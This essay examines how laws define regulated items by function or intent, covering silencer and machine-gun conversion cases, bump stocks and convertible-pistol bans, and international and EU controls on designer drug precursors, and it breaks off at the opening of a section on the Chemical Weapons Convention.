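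Hatchet Speed, a former naval reservist from Virginia, bought three of these devices for $887.49. He had ordered four registered silencers through the legal process a few weeks before, and he bought the devices within days of hearing that the silencers were still awaiting approval. He later told an undercover FBI employee how someone could convert the devices, and agreed that they might be useful in the political violence he was talking about. The FBI found the devices in his storage unit but none of the tools needed to convert them. His first jury could not reach a verdict, but a second convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to 36 months in prison.

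The trial judge told the jury that a device could count as a silencer before it worked, and that they should judge its purpose by its "objective design features". On appeal, the *us v speed appellant brief* (2025) argued that this gave too much weight to the hardware and too little to what Speed meant to do. It said the judge had excluded statements showing that he did not intend to modify the devices without first filing the proper paperwork.

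In *United States of America v. Hatchet M. Speed*, appeals judges Quattlebaum, Wilkinson and Richardson (2026) upheld the conviction. They reasoned that the Act covers a device "for" silencing a gun, and that "for" refers to the device's purpose, whether or not it works yet. In an extract published by Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2026), the court adds that the clause on combinations of parts removes any remaining doubt. The court also found that the devices would have worked badly for cleaning and very well as silencers. Because the evidence from both the devices and Speed's own words was so strong, the case gives little guidance on a defendant who has the same device and has said nothing about it.

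The Eleventh Circuit described a similar defence by a man named Rabel, who held a responsible position at a licensed gun business. He argued that his job allowed him to possess unconverted solvent traps. The trial judge left the matter to the jury, and the two sides disputed whether jurors should see text messages from Rabel's phone.

### Ordinary parts and separate owners

This kind of evidence is essential when every part is an everyday object, because the design then proves nothing. Under a technical bulletin quoted in NTD's *Veteran Sentenced for Unlawful Possession of Silencers He Argued Were Solvent Traps*, common items are unregulated until their owner "assembles, accumulates, or otherwise demonstrates" that they are for making a silencer. The police may therefore have no grounds to act until the owner reveals the plan or starts building. Dropping the intent requirement would be worse.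 Speed's lawyers argued that under the government's reading of the law, pillows, books and clothing could count as silencers, and the judges did not have to address that argument because his devices were so plainly covered. Congress could more safely leave intent out of the machine gun clause, since few people have an innocent reason to own a complete set of machine gun parts.

The clauses also depend on someone having all the parts. Feldman accepted in 1992 that a factory making barrels on one line and stocks on another owed no tax until it grouped them as a unit, even though its parts could have made any number of short rifles. The machine gun clause covers more because it does not require grouping, but it still refers to parts held or controlled by "a person". If two people each keep half of the parts, neither has a full set. A prosecutor would have to prove that one of them controlled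 the other's half or that they had agreed to build the gun together, and neither is true of strangers who have never been in contact.

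## Machine gun conversion devices and definition by function

A semi-automatic gun fires one shot each time the shooter pulls the trigger. A conversion device makes it keep firing on a single pull, as a machine gun does. The device's owner does not need a full set of machine gun parts, because a lawful gun supplies nearly all of them. Congress responded by defining a machine gun according to how it fires, and by counting a conversion device as a machine gun even when it is not attached to a gun.

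### The federal definition

Under the National Firearms Act of 1934, a machine gun is any weapon that fires more than one shot automatically, without manual reloading, "by a single function of the trigger". The definition also covers weapons that are designed to fire this way or can be readily restored to do so. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) explained that machine guns of the period worked in many different ways. Some fired continuously at the push of a button, and the Thompson submachine gun, or "Tommy gun", fired while the shooter held the trigger back. The Act's definition covered all of them because it described what they did.

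A further clause covers parts for converting a weapon into a machine gun. In 1981, ATF ruled that a drop-in device for certain AR-15 rifles was a machine gun in itself, because it was a "combination of parts" designed and intended for conversion. That wording left it arguable whether a one-piece device counted. Congress settled the question in 1986 by adding "any part designed and intended solely and exclusively" for conversion, according to an amendment note published by Justia.

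In the same year, Congress made it a crime to transfer or possess a machine gun, with exceptions for government agencies and for guns that people lawfully owned before the ban took effect. Civilians can still trade those older guns with federal approval, but nobody can register a new one for private use. Since a conversion device is legally a machine gun, these rules apply to it too.

ATF's 1981 ruling did not apply to devices made before 1 November 1981, which spared their owners but left some unregistered devices in circulation. To limit the problem, the agency relied on the combination-of-parts clause, under which anyone who keeps one of these older devices together with certain machine gun components possesses a machine gun.

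In 1982 and 1983, ATF went further and classified several complete guns as machine guns, although their makers had built them to fire one shot at a time. It reasoned that a gun can be "designed to shoot" automatically without ever having done so, if its design allows automatic fire after a simple change to its existing parts. In principle, this let the agency regulate a gun because it was easy to convert. But the reasoning does not fit the pistols that worry state legislators today, because converting them means adding a new part.

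### Pistol switches and home printing

Most of the recent concern is about "switches", which are conversion devices for pistols. They are often called Glock switches because Glock makes most of the pistols that accept them. According to ATF's national figures, the authorities recovered 814 conversion devices of all kinds between 2012 and 2016, and 5,454 in the next five years. The Connecticut Attorney General reported that ATF traced 31 in the state in 2023. Some of the national increase may reflect better detection, since a switch is easy to overlook. *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Prohibiting the Sale and Importation of Pistols* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2026) compares a switch to a Lego in size.

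A single device can cause severe harm. In 2022, a converted Glock was among the guns used in a Sacramento shootout that killed six people and injured twelve, and police recovered more than 110 shell casings. The Brady Campaign, a gun-control group, cited the shootout in testimony summarised in *AB 1127* (2025), the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's analysis of a bill on convertible pistols. The group also said that people can buy a switch online for $25 or print one at home.

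The federal ban did not end the supply of switches because people can print them at home. The ban is strict, since possessing the part alone is a serious crime and prosecutors do not have to prove that its owner ever fitted it to a gun. But as with printed guns, officials have no shipment to inspect and no sale to trace when someone prints a switch at home. The police may learn of it only when they recover the gun, possibly after someone has fired it. Widening the definition would not help them find printed switches, which it already covers.

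### Bump stocks and *Garland v. Cargill*

With bump stocks, the problem was the definition itself. A bump stock replaces the part of a rifle that rests against the shoulder and lets the rest of the gun slide back and forth. The shooter keeps the trigger finger still and pushes the gun forward with the other hand. After each shot, recoil moves the trigger away from the finger, and the forward pressure brings it back, firing the next shot.

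ATF had concluded more than ten times that a rifle with a bump stock was not a machine gun. In October 2017, a gunman using bump stocks fired hundreds of rounds into a concert crowd in Las Vegas, killing 58 people and wounding over 500. Members of Congress proposed bans, but none passed. Instead, ATF issued a rule in 2018 that reinterpreted the 1934 definition and gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender their bump stocks. Michael Cargill surrendered two under protest and sued.

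In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled for Cargill by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote the majority opinion and Justice Sotomayor the dissent. Both justices used the same 1930s dictionary, which defined "function" as the "mode of action" by which a thing fulfils its purpose, but they disagreed about which action counts.

Thomas focused on the trigger, which on a semi-automatic rifle has to return to its starting position before the gun can fire again. He counted each cycle of the trigger as one function. A bump stock speeds up the cycles, but each still fires only one shot. He compared its effect to that of a shooter "with a lightning-fast trigger finger".

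Sotomayor read "single function of the trigger" to mean one act by the shooter that starts a burst of fire. On that reading, someone using a bump stock has to act on the trigger only once. She had good historical evidence for this. The president of the National Rifle Association had proposed the phrase to Congress in 1934, and had used "a single pull of the trigger" to mean the same thing. House and Senate reports also referred to a single pull. When the justices asked Cargill's lawyer for evidence from 1934 that the phrase referred to the gun's mechanics, he could not offer any.

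Thomas replied that ATF's reading contradicted itself, because the agency counted pushing the rifle forward against the finger as a function of the trigger for the first shot but not for the second and third. He also pointed out that a skilled shooter can get a similar effect from an ordinary rifle with no accessory, and everyone agreed that such a rifle is not a machine gun. Sotomayor answered that the bump stock replaces the strength and skill needed to do this by hand.

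The majority also reasoned that even if the whole burst came from one function of the trigger, the rifle would not fire "automatically", because the shooter has to keep up the right forward pressure with the other hand. Thomas compared it to a pump-action shotgun that can fire repeatedly while the shooter holds the trigger and works the pump. ATF accepts that such a shotgun is not automatic. Sotomayor objected that this reasoning would also exclude ordinary machine guns, since their users have to maintain pressure on the trigger instead of the front grip.

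On the mechanics, Thomas's reading is precise and easy to apply. Sotomayor's fits better with what legislators said in 1934 and with the danger they had in mind. She gave these rates of fire:

| Gun and shooter | Rounds per minute | Machine gun under the ruling? |
|---|---|---|
| AR-15, ordinary shooter | About 60 | No |
| AR-15, professional sport shooter | Up to 180 | No |
| AR-15 with a bump stock | 400 to 800 | No |
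| M16 military rifle in automatic mode | 700 to 950 | Yes |

A rifle with a bump stock has a rate of fire closer to an M16's than to an ordinary AR-15's, but the law groups it with the AR-15. One seller advertised bump stocks as "the closest you can get to full auto and still be legal". ATF argued that courts should not read a statute in a way that makes it easy to evade. Thomas answered that a law can be narrower than its purpose and still be useful, and that this one still covered all traditional machine guns. He wrote that Congress could have defined a machine gun by its rate of fire but had chosen a different test.

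Justice Samuel Alito joined the majority but conceded most of the dissent's practical point. He thought there was "little doubt" that the Congress that wrote the definition would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock. Still, he thought the text was clear and that Congress could amend it.

### Forced reset triggers

The decision soon affected forced reset triggers, which push the trigger back against the shooter's finger after each shot, so that steady pressure produces continuous fire. Sotomayor wrote that to the shooter, a rifle with one feels much like an M16. ATF had long classified these devices as machine guns, but under the majority's reasoning each reset begins a new function of the trigger. Cargill's lawyer had been more cautious and placed them among the "harder cases", where it might be unclear what the trigger is.

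In July 2024, Judge Reed O'Connor, who also heard the litigation over gun kits, applied *Cargill* and held that forced reset triggers are not machine guns. The Justice Department at first disputed that view, but in May 2025 it settled with Rare Breed Triggers, the best-known manufacturer. The government agreed to end its litigation and return triggers it had taken. The company agreed not to design the devices for pistols and to enforce its patents against imitators.

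The settlement is an odd substitute for a statute. The restriction on pistols comes from one company's promise, and that company's patents, which will expire, partly hold back other manufacturers. The 1934 definition did not change, and states can still ban the triggers under their own laws.

### Laws on the pistol itself

Because switches are hard to find, several states have targeted the guns that accept them. California's AB 1127, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, has forbidden licensed dealers to sell a "machinegun-convertible pistol" since 1 July 2026. The definition combines a test of the pistol's parts with a test of how easily it can be converted. The pistol must have a cruciform trigger bar, which is part of the trigger mechanism, and someone must be able to add a switch and convert it readily by hand or with common household tools.

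Neither ease of conversion nor a named part would have worked well as the only test. Gun Owners of California objected that nearly all semi-automatic pistols are convertible in theory, and a law based only on ease of conversion might have led to long disputes over which ones count. Naming a part keeps most pistols out, but it also shows manufacturers exactly what to change. In this case that is the aim, because legislators wanted companies to change their designs so that a switch no longer works.

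A redesigned pistol could satisfy the wording of a law yet be barely harder to convert. AB 1127 addresses one such redesign in advance. According to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety, a polymer notch moulded into the frame does not prevent ready conversion, so a pistol with one is still covered. Legislators can write such a clause only for workarounds they already know about, and must rely on the general wording about ready conversion for the rest.

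Under the bill, a first offence carries a fine of up to $1,000, and a third offence brings a criminal conviction and the loss of the dealer's licence. The exemptions are broad. Dealers can sell stock they received before 1 January 2026, private owners can sell to each other through a dealer, and many police agencies can keep buying. The committee's staff noted that dealers and buyers might stock up before the deadline. They also counted 54 Glock models on California's list of handguns approved for sale, all of which would become unavailable, and asked whether a ban on what is in effect one brand was "sufficiently tailored" to that brand's criminal misuse.

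Other states' laws differ in their details. Maryland's governor approved its law on 26 May 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027. It covers manufacturers and buyers as well as sellers, and according to LegiScan's *MD SB334* (2026), the State Police must publish a list of the prohibited pistols. Dealers therefore won't have to judge how easily someone could convert a gun, but the list will need updating.

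Connecticut's law, like California's, covers pistols that have a cruciform trigger bar and can be readily altered. Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Ban On 'Convertible Pistols' Is Too Vague* reports Glock's argument that the law should not apply to its pistols and is unconstitutionally vague if it does. Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Wouldn't Clarify Convertible Pistol Sale Ban* reports the company's complaint that state officials gave no clear answer when it asked about particular models. If the state had published a list of covered models, Glock would at least have had a clear answer that it could challenge.

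Manufacturers have begun to change their products, though they don't always admit why. According to NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, Glock announced design changes after California passed its law but denied that the law was the cause. Connecticut Attorney General William Tong warned Ruger to make its RXM pistol safer or "answer to a lawsuit".

Gun Owners of California blamed the state for part of the problem, saying that its list of approved handguns kept out newer Glock models designed to resist switches. The complaint is plausible, because new pistols must meet demanding requirements to get onto the list. If it is right, the list was blocking the redesign that a different California law now requires.

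### The lawsuits

The main legal objection to banning these pistols is that they are ordinary weapons in common lawful use. In Reason's *The DOJ challenges Virginia's 'assault firearm' law and California's Glock ban* (2026), the federal official Harmeet Dhillon argues that banning such arms violates the Second Amendment. Opponents add that the switch is already illegal, so the state should punish people who fit one and leave other owners alone. In *Federal Judge Halts State's Ban on Glock Sales* (2026), Cam Edwards, a writer for the gun-rights site Bearing Arms, compares the issue to sawn-off shotguns, noting that the Supreme Court let Congress restrict those without approving a ban on all shotguns.

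Supporters reply that the ban on switches has failed to keep them off the street and that only the manufacturer can make them useless. Assemblymember Jesse Gabriel, who wrote the California bill, called the pistols' convertibility a "design flaw" that most handguns do not share, so buyers would still have plenty of choice. A witness quoted by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) likewise said that pistols sold in the state should not be designed to accept a switch. The argument is reasonable for new guns, but a design rule does little about the convertible pistols that people already own, which California residents may keep and resell.

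The first judges to consider these laws have reached different results. The National Rifle Association and two other groups challenged AB 1127 but later dropped the case, according to *Landmark Legislation Closing DIY Machine Gun Loophole Goes Into Effect*, from the Office of Assemblymember Jesse Gabriel. The Justice Department sued on the day the law took effect, under a statute about law-enforcement agencies with a pattern of violating people's rights. It argued that California's officers would violate people's rights by enforcing the ban.

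Judge Monica Ramirez Almadani refused to block the law while the case continued. She thought the constitutional claim might have merit but doubted the government's "novel approach" to bringing it, according to extracts in *California Glock Ban Won't Be Halted After Judge Denies DOJ Motion* (Edwards, 2026). She also found no irreparable harm, partly because the exemptions, which weakened the ban, let people go on acquiring the pistols.

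In Connecticut, a cut-off date had the opposite effect. Its law covered only newly made pistols and was due to take effect on 1 October 2026. The day before, Judge Kari Dooley granted a preliminary injunction to Glock and the National Shooting Sports Foundation, a trade group. The state had compared its law to early rules on testing guns for safety and to the long-standing restrictions on machine guns. Dooley found some merit in the comparison but said it was probably not enough. *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho* (Hutchison, 2026) reports that she wrote that the state had not explained why a pistol made on 30 September needed no regulation, while the same pistol made 24 hours later was dangerous enough to restrict. Tong said the state would continue to defend the law.

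Maryland's law also drew a lawsuit within hours of the governor's signature, The Daily BS's *Another Democrat Led Glock Ban Hits Legal Quicksand* (2026) reported. The Supreme Court has agreed to decide whether state and local bans on semi-automatic rifles violate the Second Amendment, according to CT Mirror's *SCOTUS to consider striking down CT assault weapons ban* (2026), and the outcome of all these cases may depend on its ruling. A broad ruling for gun owners would make a ban on popular pistols much harder to defend.

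### Choosing the function

The 1934 definition of a machine gun covers devices that a list written at the time would have missed. It covers a pistol with a 3D-printed switch because the pistol fires repeatedly at one pull of the trigger. ATF has also treated motorised devices that work a trigger repeatedly as machine guns since 1982, and a federal appeals court agreed in a 2003 case.

The definition failed on bump stocks because the function it names is only a proxy for the harm. Legislators feared rapid, sustained fire, and in 1934 a gun capable of it generally fired many shots for each function of the trigger. Later inventors found ways to fire rapidly with only one shot per function of the trigger, and the courts had to follow the definition's wording.

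A definition can target the harm more directly. A separate California law on "multiburst trigger activators" covers certain trigger devices that increase a gun's rate of fire, so a prosecutor does not have to show that the trigger functions only once. But a test based on speed has its own problems. Without a minimum, even a slight increase might count, and a minimum would have the usual weakness of a threshold. The rate also depends on the shooter, so a law covering every gun that an expert could fire at 400 rounds a minute might cover many ordinary rifles. California avoids that result by considering what the device adds instead of how fast the gun can fire, although courts may still have to decide whether a small increase is enough.

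## Drug precursors and the chemicals designed to replace them

Drug makers get around lists of controlled chemicals by using designer precursors, which they can convert into the listed ones. Gun designers can split a receiver in only a limited number of ways, but a chemist can alter a molecule in dozens of small ways, and officials have to add each new substance to the list by name.

### The 1988 convention

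The main international rules on drug precursors are in the 1988 UN Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances. Article 12 requires each state to take the measures it thinks appropriate to prevent diversion, the movement of precursors from lawful trade to illegal drug makers. It covers the chemicals listed in two tables. Table I lists mainly chemicals that become part of the drug, and Table II lists mainly solvents, acids and other supplies. Controls on Table I are tighter because an importing country can require advance notice of each shipment.

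A state can propose a new chemical for the tables, and so can the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), the expert body that monitors the drug treaties. The Board assesses whether drug makers use the chemical frequently and whether the harm justifies international action. It must also consider how easily drug makers could switch to something else, which shows that the drafters foresaw substitution. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs then votes. But because the drafters required frequent use, a substitute had to be established in the drug trade before the UN could list it.

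This system suits chemicals with a large lawful trade, because the companies that sell them can report suspicious orders. EU companies use about 10.6 million tonnes of precursors a year in products such as medicines, batteries and fertilisers, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025), which accompanied a plan to rewrite the EU's rules. Under the current rules, a company needs a licence to trade in Category 1 chemicals, which supply the core of the drug molecule.

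The EU rules also treat a mixture as a listed chemical if someone can easily extract that chemical from it. This resembles the ready conversion test in US gun law, but it applies only to mixtures, not to a different molecule that someone can easily convert into the listed one.

### Substitutes for one amphetamine precursor

Perfume and flavouring companies use BMK, which is also a key precursor of amphetamine. The EU has listed it as a Category 1 drug precursor since the 1990s. Around 2010, traffickers began to use designer precursors, which have no known lawful use outside research.

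One of the first substitutes for BMK was APAAN, which the EU listed at the end of 2013. Another, APAA, became common in 2018. Traffickers expected the EU to list it and quickly moved on to a third, MAPA. The EU listed both in 2020 and added two more substitutes, EAPA and DEPAPD, in 2022. The European Commission published these figures for EU seizures of key precursors, covering all drugs:

| Year | Designer precursors (tonnes) | Traditional precursors (tonnes) | EU listings |
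|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 53.4 | 37.3 | APAAN, at the end of the year |
| 2014 | 11.7 | 3.4 | |
| 2015 | 7.2 | 8.9 | |
| 2018 | 70.3 | 10.7 | |
| 2020 | 36.1 | 6.5 | APAA, MAPA and others |
| 2021 | 16.6 | 7.3 | |
| 2022 | 40.8 | 6.8 | EAPA, DEPAPD and others |
| 2023 | 131.1 | 14.2 | |

Seizures of designer precursors fell after the listings of 2013 and 2020, but each time they later rose above their earlier level. This took about five years after the first listing and two after the second.

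The fall in seizures of designer precursors in 2014 may only reflect an unusual 2013, because seizures of traditional precursors, most of which had been under control for years, fell even more steeply. The fall in 2021 is easier to attribute to the new listings, because seizures of designer precursors more than halved while those of traditional ones rose slightly.

The effect on single substances is much clearer. In the seven years before the EU listed APAA, authorities seized 57,000 kg of it, and in the three years afterwards they seized 62 kg. The European Commission looked at nine designer precursors and found that the number of seizures roughly halved after listing, while the volume seized fell to 9 percent of its earlier level over 36 months. But BMK glycidic acid stayed widely available, partly because the UN had not yet listed it, and smugglers still ship APAAN under false labels.

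Together with the annual totals, these results suggest that traffickers largely replaced the listed chemicals with others. We cannot tell from seizure counts for one substance whether a drug maker has stopped or changed supplier. Substitution adds work for drug makers, who have to convert the designer precursor before they can use it, but the extra step also produces more toxic waste, which they often dump illegally.

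EAPA first appeared in seizures in 2020, the EU listed it in 2022, and authorities seized none in 2023. But a listing usually takes 10 to 17 months, and the European Commission acknowledges that traffickers can design a replacement in less time. Customs officers may also fail to recognise the replacement, because their handheld scanners compare samples with a library of known substances and a new chemical often isn't in it. New chemicals often lack a standard registration number as well.

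### A list, a family or a formula

One response is to list many possible substitutes at once. In an annex to its assessment, the European Commission compared three ways to do this, drawing on work by experts from the EU Drugs Agency, its own research centre, customs laboratories, Belgium and the Netherlands. The experts used about 110 possible designer precursors of amphetamine, methamphetamine and ecstasy as their example.

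The simplest technique is a long list that names each substance individually. A company can search its catalogue for the names, and a court can see at once whether a substance is on the list. But the list omits anything its drafters did not think of. A precise public list can also serve as a set of instructions, a problem Evans described in export control.

Family scheduling names a base molecule and covers whole classes of chemicals derived from it, such as its esters. Drafters can limit a family by size, for example to esters with up to six carbon atoms in a certain part of the molecule. According to the Commission, this technique would add 56 substances that are not on the list but miss 18 that are.

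Some chemical families have no natural size limit. The Commission thought an unlimited rule would be safe for one such family because none of its members has a known lawful use. But it concluded that an unlimited rule for another group would "inevitably include substances with legal use".

The third technique is a general formula. It shows the core the molecules share, marks the positions where other groups of atoms can attach, and states which groups count at each position. Any substance either fits the formula or does not. The Commission's version covers 173 substances, including 73 that are not on the list. It leaves out 6 listed substances because their structures are so different that including them would have made the formula disproportionately complex.

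| Technique | Substances covered | Covered but not on the list | On the list but missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | About 110 | 0 | 0 |
| Families | No total given | 56 | 18 |
| Formula | 173 | 73 | 6 |

The Commission's counts do not add up exactly. Taking 73 from 173 leaves 100 listed substances, and adding the 6 omissions makes 106 instead of 110. Its additions for the separate families total 63, not 56. These differences are too small to change the comparison.

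On these numbers the formula does better than the families, since it misses fewer known substances and adds more new ones. But the experts wrote the formula to fit the list, so it was bound to cover most of it. A fairer test would be to write a formula from the designer precursors known in one year and count how many of the designer precursors seized in later years it covers. Traffickers can also read the formula and look for a group of atoms it leaves out.

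A general description also takes more work to check. Companies told the Commission's consultants that checking one new substance against their products takes 1 to 2 hours if it has a registration number, and 7 to 12 hours with another identification method the consultants tested. The Commission nevertheless assumed an average of 1.5 hours when it estimated the cost of its plans. It expected the EU Drugs Agency's planned database to help with identification and argued that checking related substances together should be quicker than checking each one separately.

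On that assumption, about 1,200 companies would spend €7.7 million in total on checks under the Commission's preferred plan, which covers 100 to 200 designer precursors. A broader version covering 300 to 400 would cost them €20.5 million. If each check took 7 to 12 hours, both figures would be roughly five to eight times higher.

The authorities that would enforce the rules were also cautious. Only 6 of the 27 that answered a survey wanted to list as many chemicals in advance as possible, while 13 wanted a limited extension or none. When the Commission published its assessment, no country had used a formula for drug precursors. Two EU countries had used one for new recreational drugs, together with a list of named substances and a list of exemptions.

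### Family rules for finished drugs

Lawmakers faced the same problem earlier with the drugs themselves. In 1986 the US Congress passed the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act (the Analogue Act) to cover new drugs that imitated banned ones. The law treats a substance as a banned drug if it is meant for human consumption and its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in either of the two strictest schedules. Courts have generally also required that the substance have a similar effect on the user, or that the seller claim or intend that it will.

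The Analogue Act doesn't rely on a list of banned drugs, so it can apply to a drug on the day someone invents it. However, nobody can say in advance exactly how similar a drug must be to a controlled one to count as an analogue, and expert witnesses at trial may disagree. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that defendants knew they were dealing in a controlled substance, or knew the features that made their drug an analogue. This protects people who make an honest mistake but makes convictions harder to get.

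Congress took a different approach to fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid. In February 2018, the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned fentanyl-related substances as a class. The HALT Fentanyl Act, signed in July 2025, made the ban permanent. It names five kinds of change to the fentanyl molecule and covers any substance that results from one or more of them, unless the law already lists it separately. A prosecutor has to show only that the molecule fits the description, not that it affects users as fentanyl does.

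The European Commission cites testimony from the US Justice Department that the 2018 US class ban greatly slowed the arrival of new fentanyl-related drugs. The department had a stake in the policy, and the ban's effect is hard to separate from that of a similar ban China introduced in April 2019. Sellers have also turned to nitazenes, opioids that a ban on fentanyl-related drugs does not cover because their structure is different.

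A rule that describes chemical structure is easier to adapt to precursors than the Analogue Act's test of similar effects. Nobody takes a precursor for its effect, so a court would have no effects to compare. The closest equivalent would be a test of how easily someone can turn the chemical into a listed one.

### Listing chemicals in advance

In 2020, the UN's International Narcotics Control Board suggested that governments list closely related chemicals together, assess chemicals faster and create a category for those with no known lawful use. In March 2022, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs adopted Resolution 65/3, which encourages states that control a chemical to consider controlling related ones that "may readily be converted or substituted" for it. The resolution doesn't require them to act, and it lets them decide which chemicals qualify. The phrase "may readily be converted" also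 appears in the US Gun Control Act.

The Commission on Narcotic Drugs made the first international listing to follow this approach in March 2024. It added esters of two designer precursors to Table I: seven esters of PMK glycidic acid, which is linked to ecstasy, and eight of BMK glycidic acid. According to the European Commission, nobody had ever detected most of these esters, so they did not meet the convention's requirement of evidence of use in drug making. Every member of the UN commission still voted for the listing. The EU had adopted its own controls on the same esters that January.

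The 2024 vote showed that governments were willing to act before a substitute reached the market. It also showed a weakness in the legal basis, because the treaty's test still refers to frequent use. The weakness was easy to overlook because the vote was unanimous, but a government that opposed a later proposal could raise it.

Several countries have gone further in their own laws, and the European Commission describes a wide range of approaches. On 1 September 2024, China began to control all esters of the two acids, not just the fifteen the UN had listed. The United States controls one fentanyl precursor together with its salts and two whole families of its derivatives. Canada controls "derivatives and analogues" of several precursors without limiting them to particular families, and names some as examples.

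Argentina and Mexico both control phenylacetic acid, an amphetamine precursor. Argentina covers all its salts and esters in a single phrase, which includes esters that nobody has yet made. Mexican officials worked with the chemical industry to name each ester separately to avoid loopholes, which gives companies a list they can check.

Canada's wording is the hardest for traffickers to design around, but also the hardest for companies to apply. A substance can be a distant chemical derivative of another and still be useless for making it. A court would have to decide how closely related a substance must be for the law to cover it, much as American courts do with analogues of finished drugs.

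### The EU proposal of December 2025

The EU had already tried a broader rule. Since 2013, a catch-all clause has made clear that member states may act on suspicious transactions in unlisted precursors. The European Commission gave three reasons why the clause failed. It did not oblige member states to adopt the necessary powers, and only a few did. Officials found it hard to gather enough evidence to justify stopping an unlisted substance. In external trade, they could block an import or export but could not seize the goods, so a trafficker could try again elsewhere.

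On 3 December 2025, the European Commission proposed a law to replace the two existing regulations, one on trade inside the EU and the other on trade across its borders. The *Proposal for a Regulation on monitoring and controlling drug precursors* (2025) would create a category for designer precursors and ban their sale, import, export, possession and use. The Commission could list them one by one or as groups "identified in a generic way", which allows both families and formulas. An urgent procedure would let new listings take effect sooner.

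Two kinds of exception would protect lawful users. A laboratory that needs a small quantity for research would only have to notify the authorities beforehand, while anyone who needs more, or has another lawful purpose, would need a licence. The Commission would also publish a list of exempt substances with a known lawful use for each group of chemicals. This list makes a broad definition less risky, because officials can exempt a useful chemical without rewriting the definition. But someone has to discover the use and ask for the exemption, and until then a company has to apply for a licence.

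A stronger catch-all clause covers chemicals outside every list and group. It would let national and customs authorities seize and confiscate an unlisted precursor if they had reasonable grounds to believe that someone intended it for illegal drugs. Intended use is therefore decisive, as it is under the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion and the catch-all clauses of export law. The clause would fill the gap left by any description of molecules, but officials would still need evidence about a particular shipment.

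The EU Drugs Agency would maintain a database of listed and unlisted precursors, with their lawful and illegal uses. Companies could use it to check whether a substance belongs to a banned group. Online marketplaces that became aware of suspicious sales of listed precursors would have to report them, but they would not have to monitor all their traffic.

The proposal has moved slowly. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body, adopted its opinion on 29 April 2026 by 195 votes with one abstention (EESC, 2026). In June, *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors*, a European Parliament research service summary, still described it as a proposal (Bąkowski, 2026). The new rules would apply only three years after adoption, to give the Commission time to build the computer system and companies time to prepare.

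Meanwhile, the EU has kept adding substances individually. It placed nine more precursors under control from 18 September 2026, the EU Drugs Agency announced (EUDA, 2026). Drug makers use eight of them to produce synthetic cathinones, a group of stimulants, and the ninth to produce amphetamine.

### Effects on price, purity and health

Precursor controls are meant to reduce drug use and the harm it causes, which seizures don't measure. The best-known American evidence comes from 1995, when the government shut down two companies that had supplied more than half of the precursors for the country's methamphetamine. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) compared drug prices, hospital records and arrests before and after the shutdown. They found that the price tripled, purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent, and amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, but they found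 no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their earlier levels within 18 months. Because the change was sudden, it is fairly safe to attribute the effect to the closures. But few markets depend so heavily on two suppliers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to an ordinary listing.

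From the mid-2000s, American states restricted over-the-counter sales of cold medicines that contain a methamphetamine precursor. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2014) used differences in when states acted to separate the effect of the laws from national trends. The number of methamphetamine laboratories fell by 36 percent, mostly because there were fewer small ones, but the study found no fall in consumption. Users could apparently still buy the drug from larger producers.

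Mexico tightened its controls on the same precursors in 2005, closed a major supplier in 2007 and banned the chemicals in 2008. Cunningham and colleagues (2010) tracked monthly admissions for methamphetamine treatment in Mexico and Texas and compared them with admissions for other drugs. Methamphetamine admissions fell temporarily by just over a tenth after the 2005 restrictions. After the supplier closed, they fell by roughly half in both places and generally stayed lower until the study period ended in 2008. The results for the ban were inconclusive because the data ended within months of it. Mexican producers later moved to a different precursor, so a short study could easily overstate the lasting benefit.

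The European Commission reviewed the research and found limited evidence that precursor controls significantly affect the price or purity of drugs, with a few exceptions such as the early US rules. Large interventions tended to work better than small ones. Some interventions were followed by a fall in the need for treatment, while others were followed by no significant change or a rise. Higher prices may also do little to reduce drug use, because demand responds only weakly to price.

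The Commission nevertheless estimated that its listings after 2020 had reduced illegal trade in precursors by 60 percent from what it would otherwise have been. It based this estimate on seizures of amphetamine and methamphetamine precursors, which fell from about 10 tonnes a quarter to 2 between 2020 and 2022. The board that reviews the Commission's impact assessments asked for a better explanation of the figure, and the Commission added caveats.

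Nobody knows the true volume of the trade, which is the main caveat. Seizures also depend on how hard the police look and whether national law lets them seize a given substance. The Commission attributed only part of the fall to the listings and called their effect temporary.

Its annual figures add to the doubt because they put seizures of designer precursors for the amphetamine group at 25.6 tonnes in 2022, or more than 6 tonnes a quarter on average. The figure of 2 tonnes may therefore refer to a narrower set of substances or to a single quarter. The estimate also ends just before 2023, when total seizures of designer precursors more than tripled.

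Even a temporary gain could justify a rule that places little burden on lawful users. The European Commission cites research by Blemings and Cunningham (2025), which found that controls on methamphetamine precursors brought temporary gains but permanently burdened lawful users. That is a serious objection to restricting cold medicines, which millions of people buy. It is a weaker objection to restricting designer precursors, because only 105 companies and institutions in the EU hold a licence for any of those already listed.

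## The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, bans chemicals according to what the holder intends to do with them. Because this rule, called the general purpose criterion, does not depend on a list, it also applies to unlisted substitutes, even chemicals that nobody has yet made. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, oversees the treaty.

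### What Article II covers

Article II of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* defines a toxic chemical as one whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. It defines a precursor as any reactant that takes part at any stage in producing a toxic chemical. On their own, these definitions would cover chlorine, many medicines and much of what a chemical factory stores.

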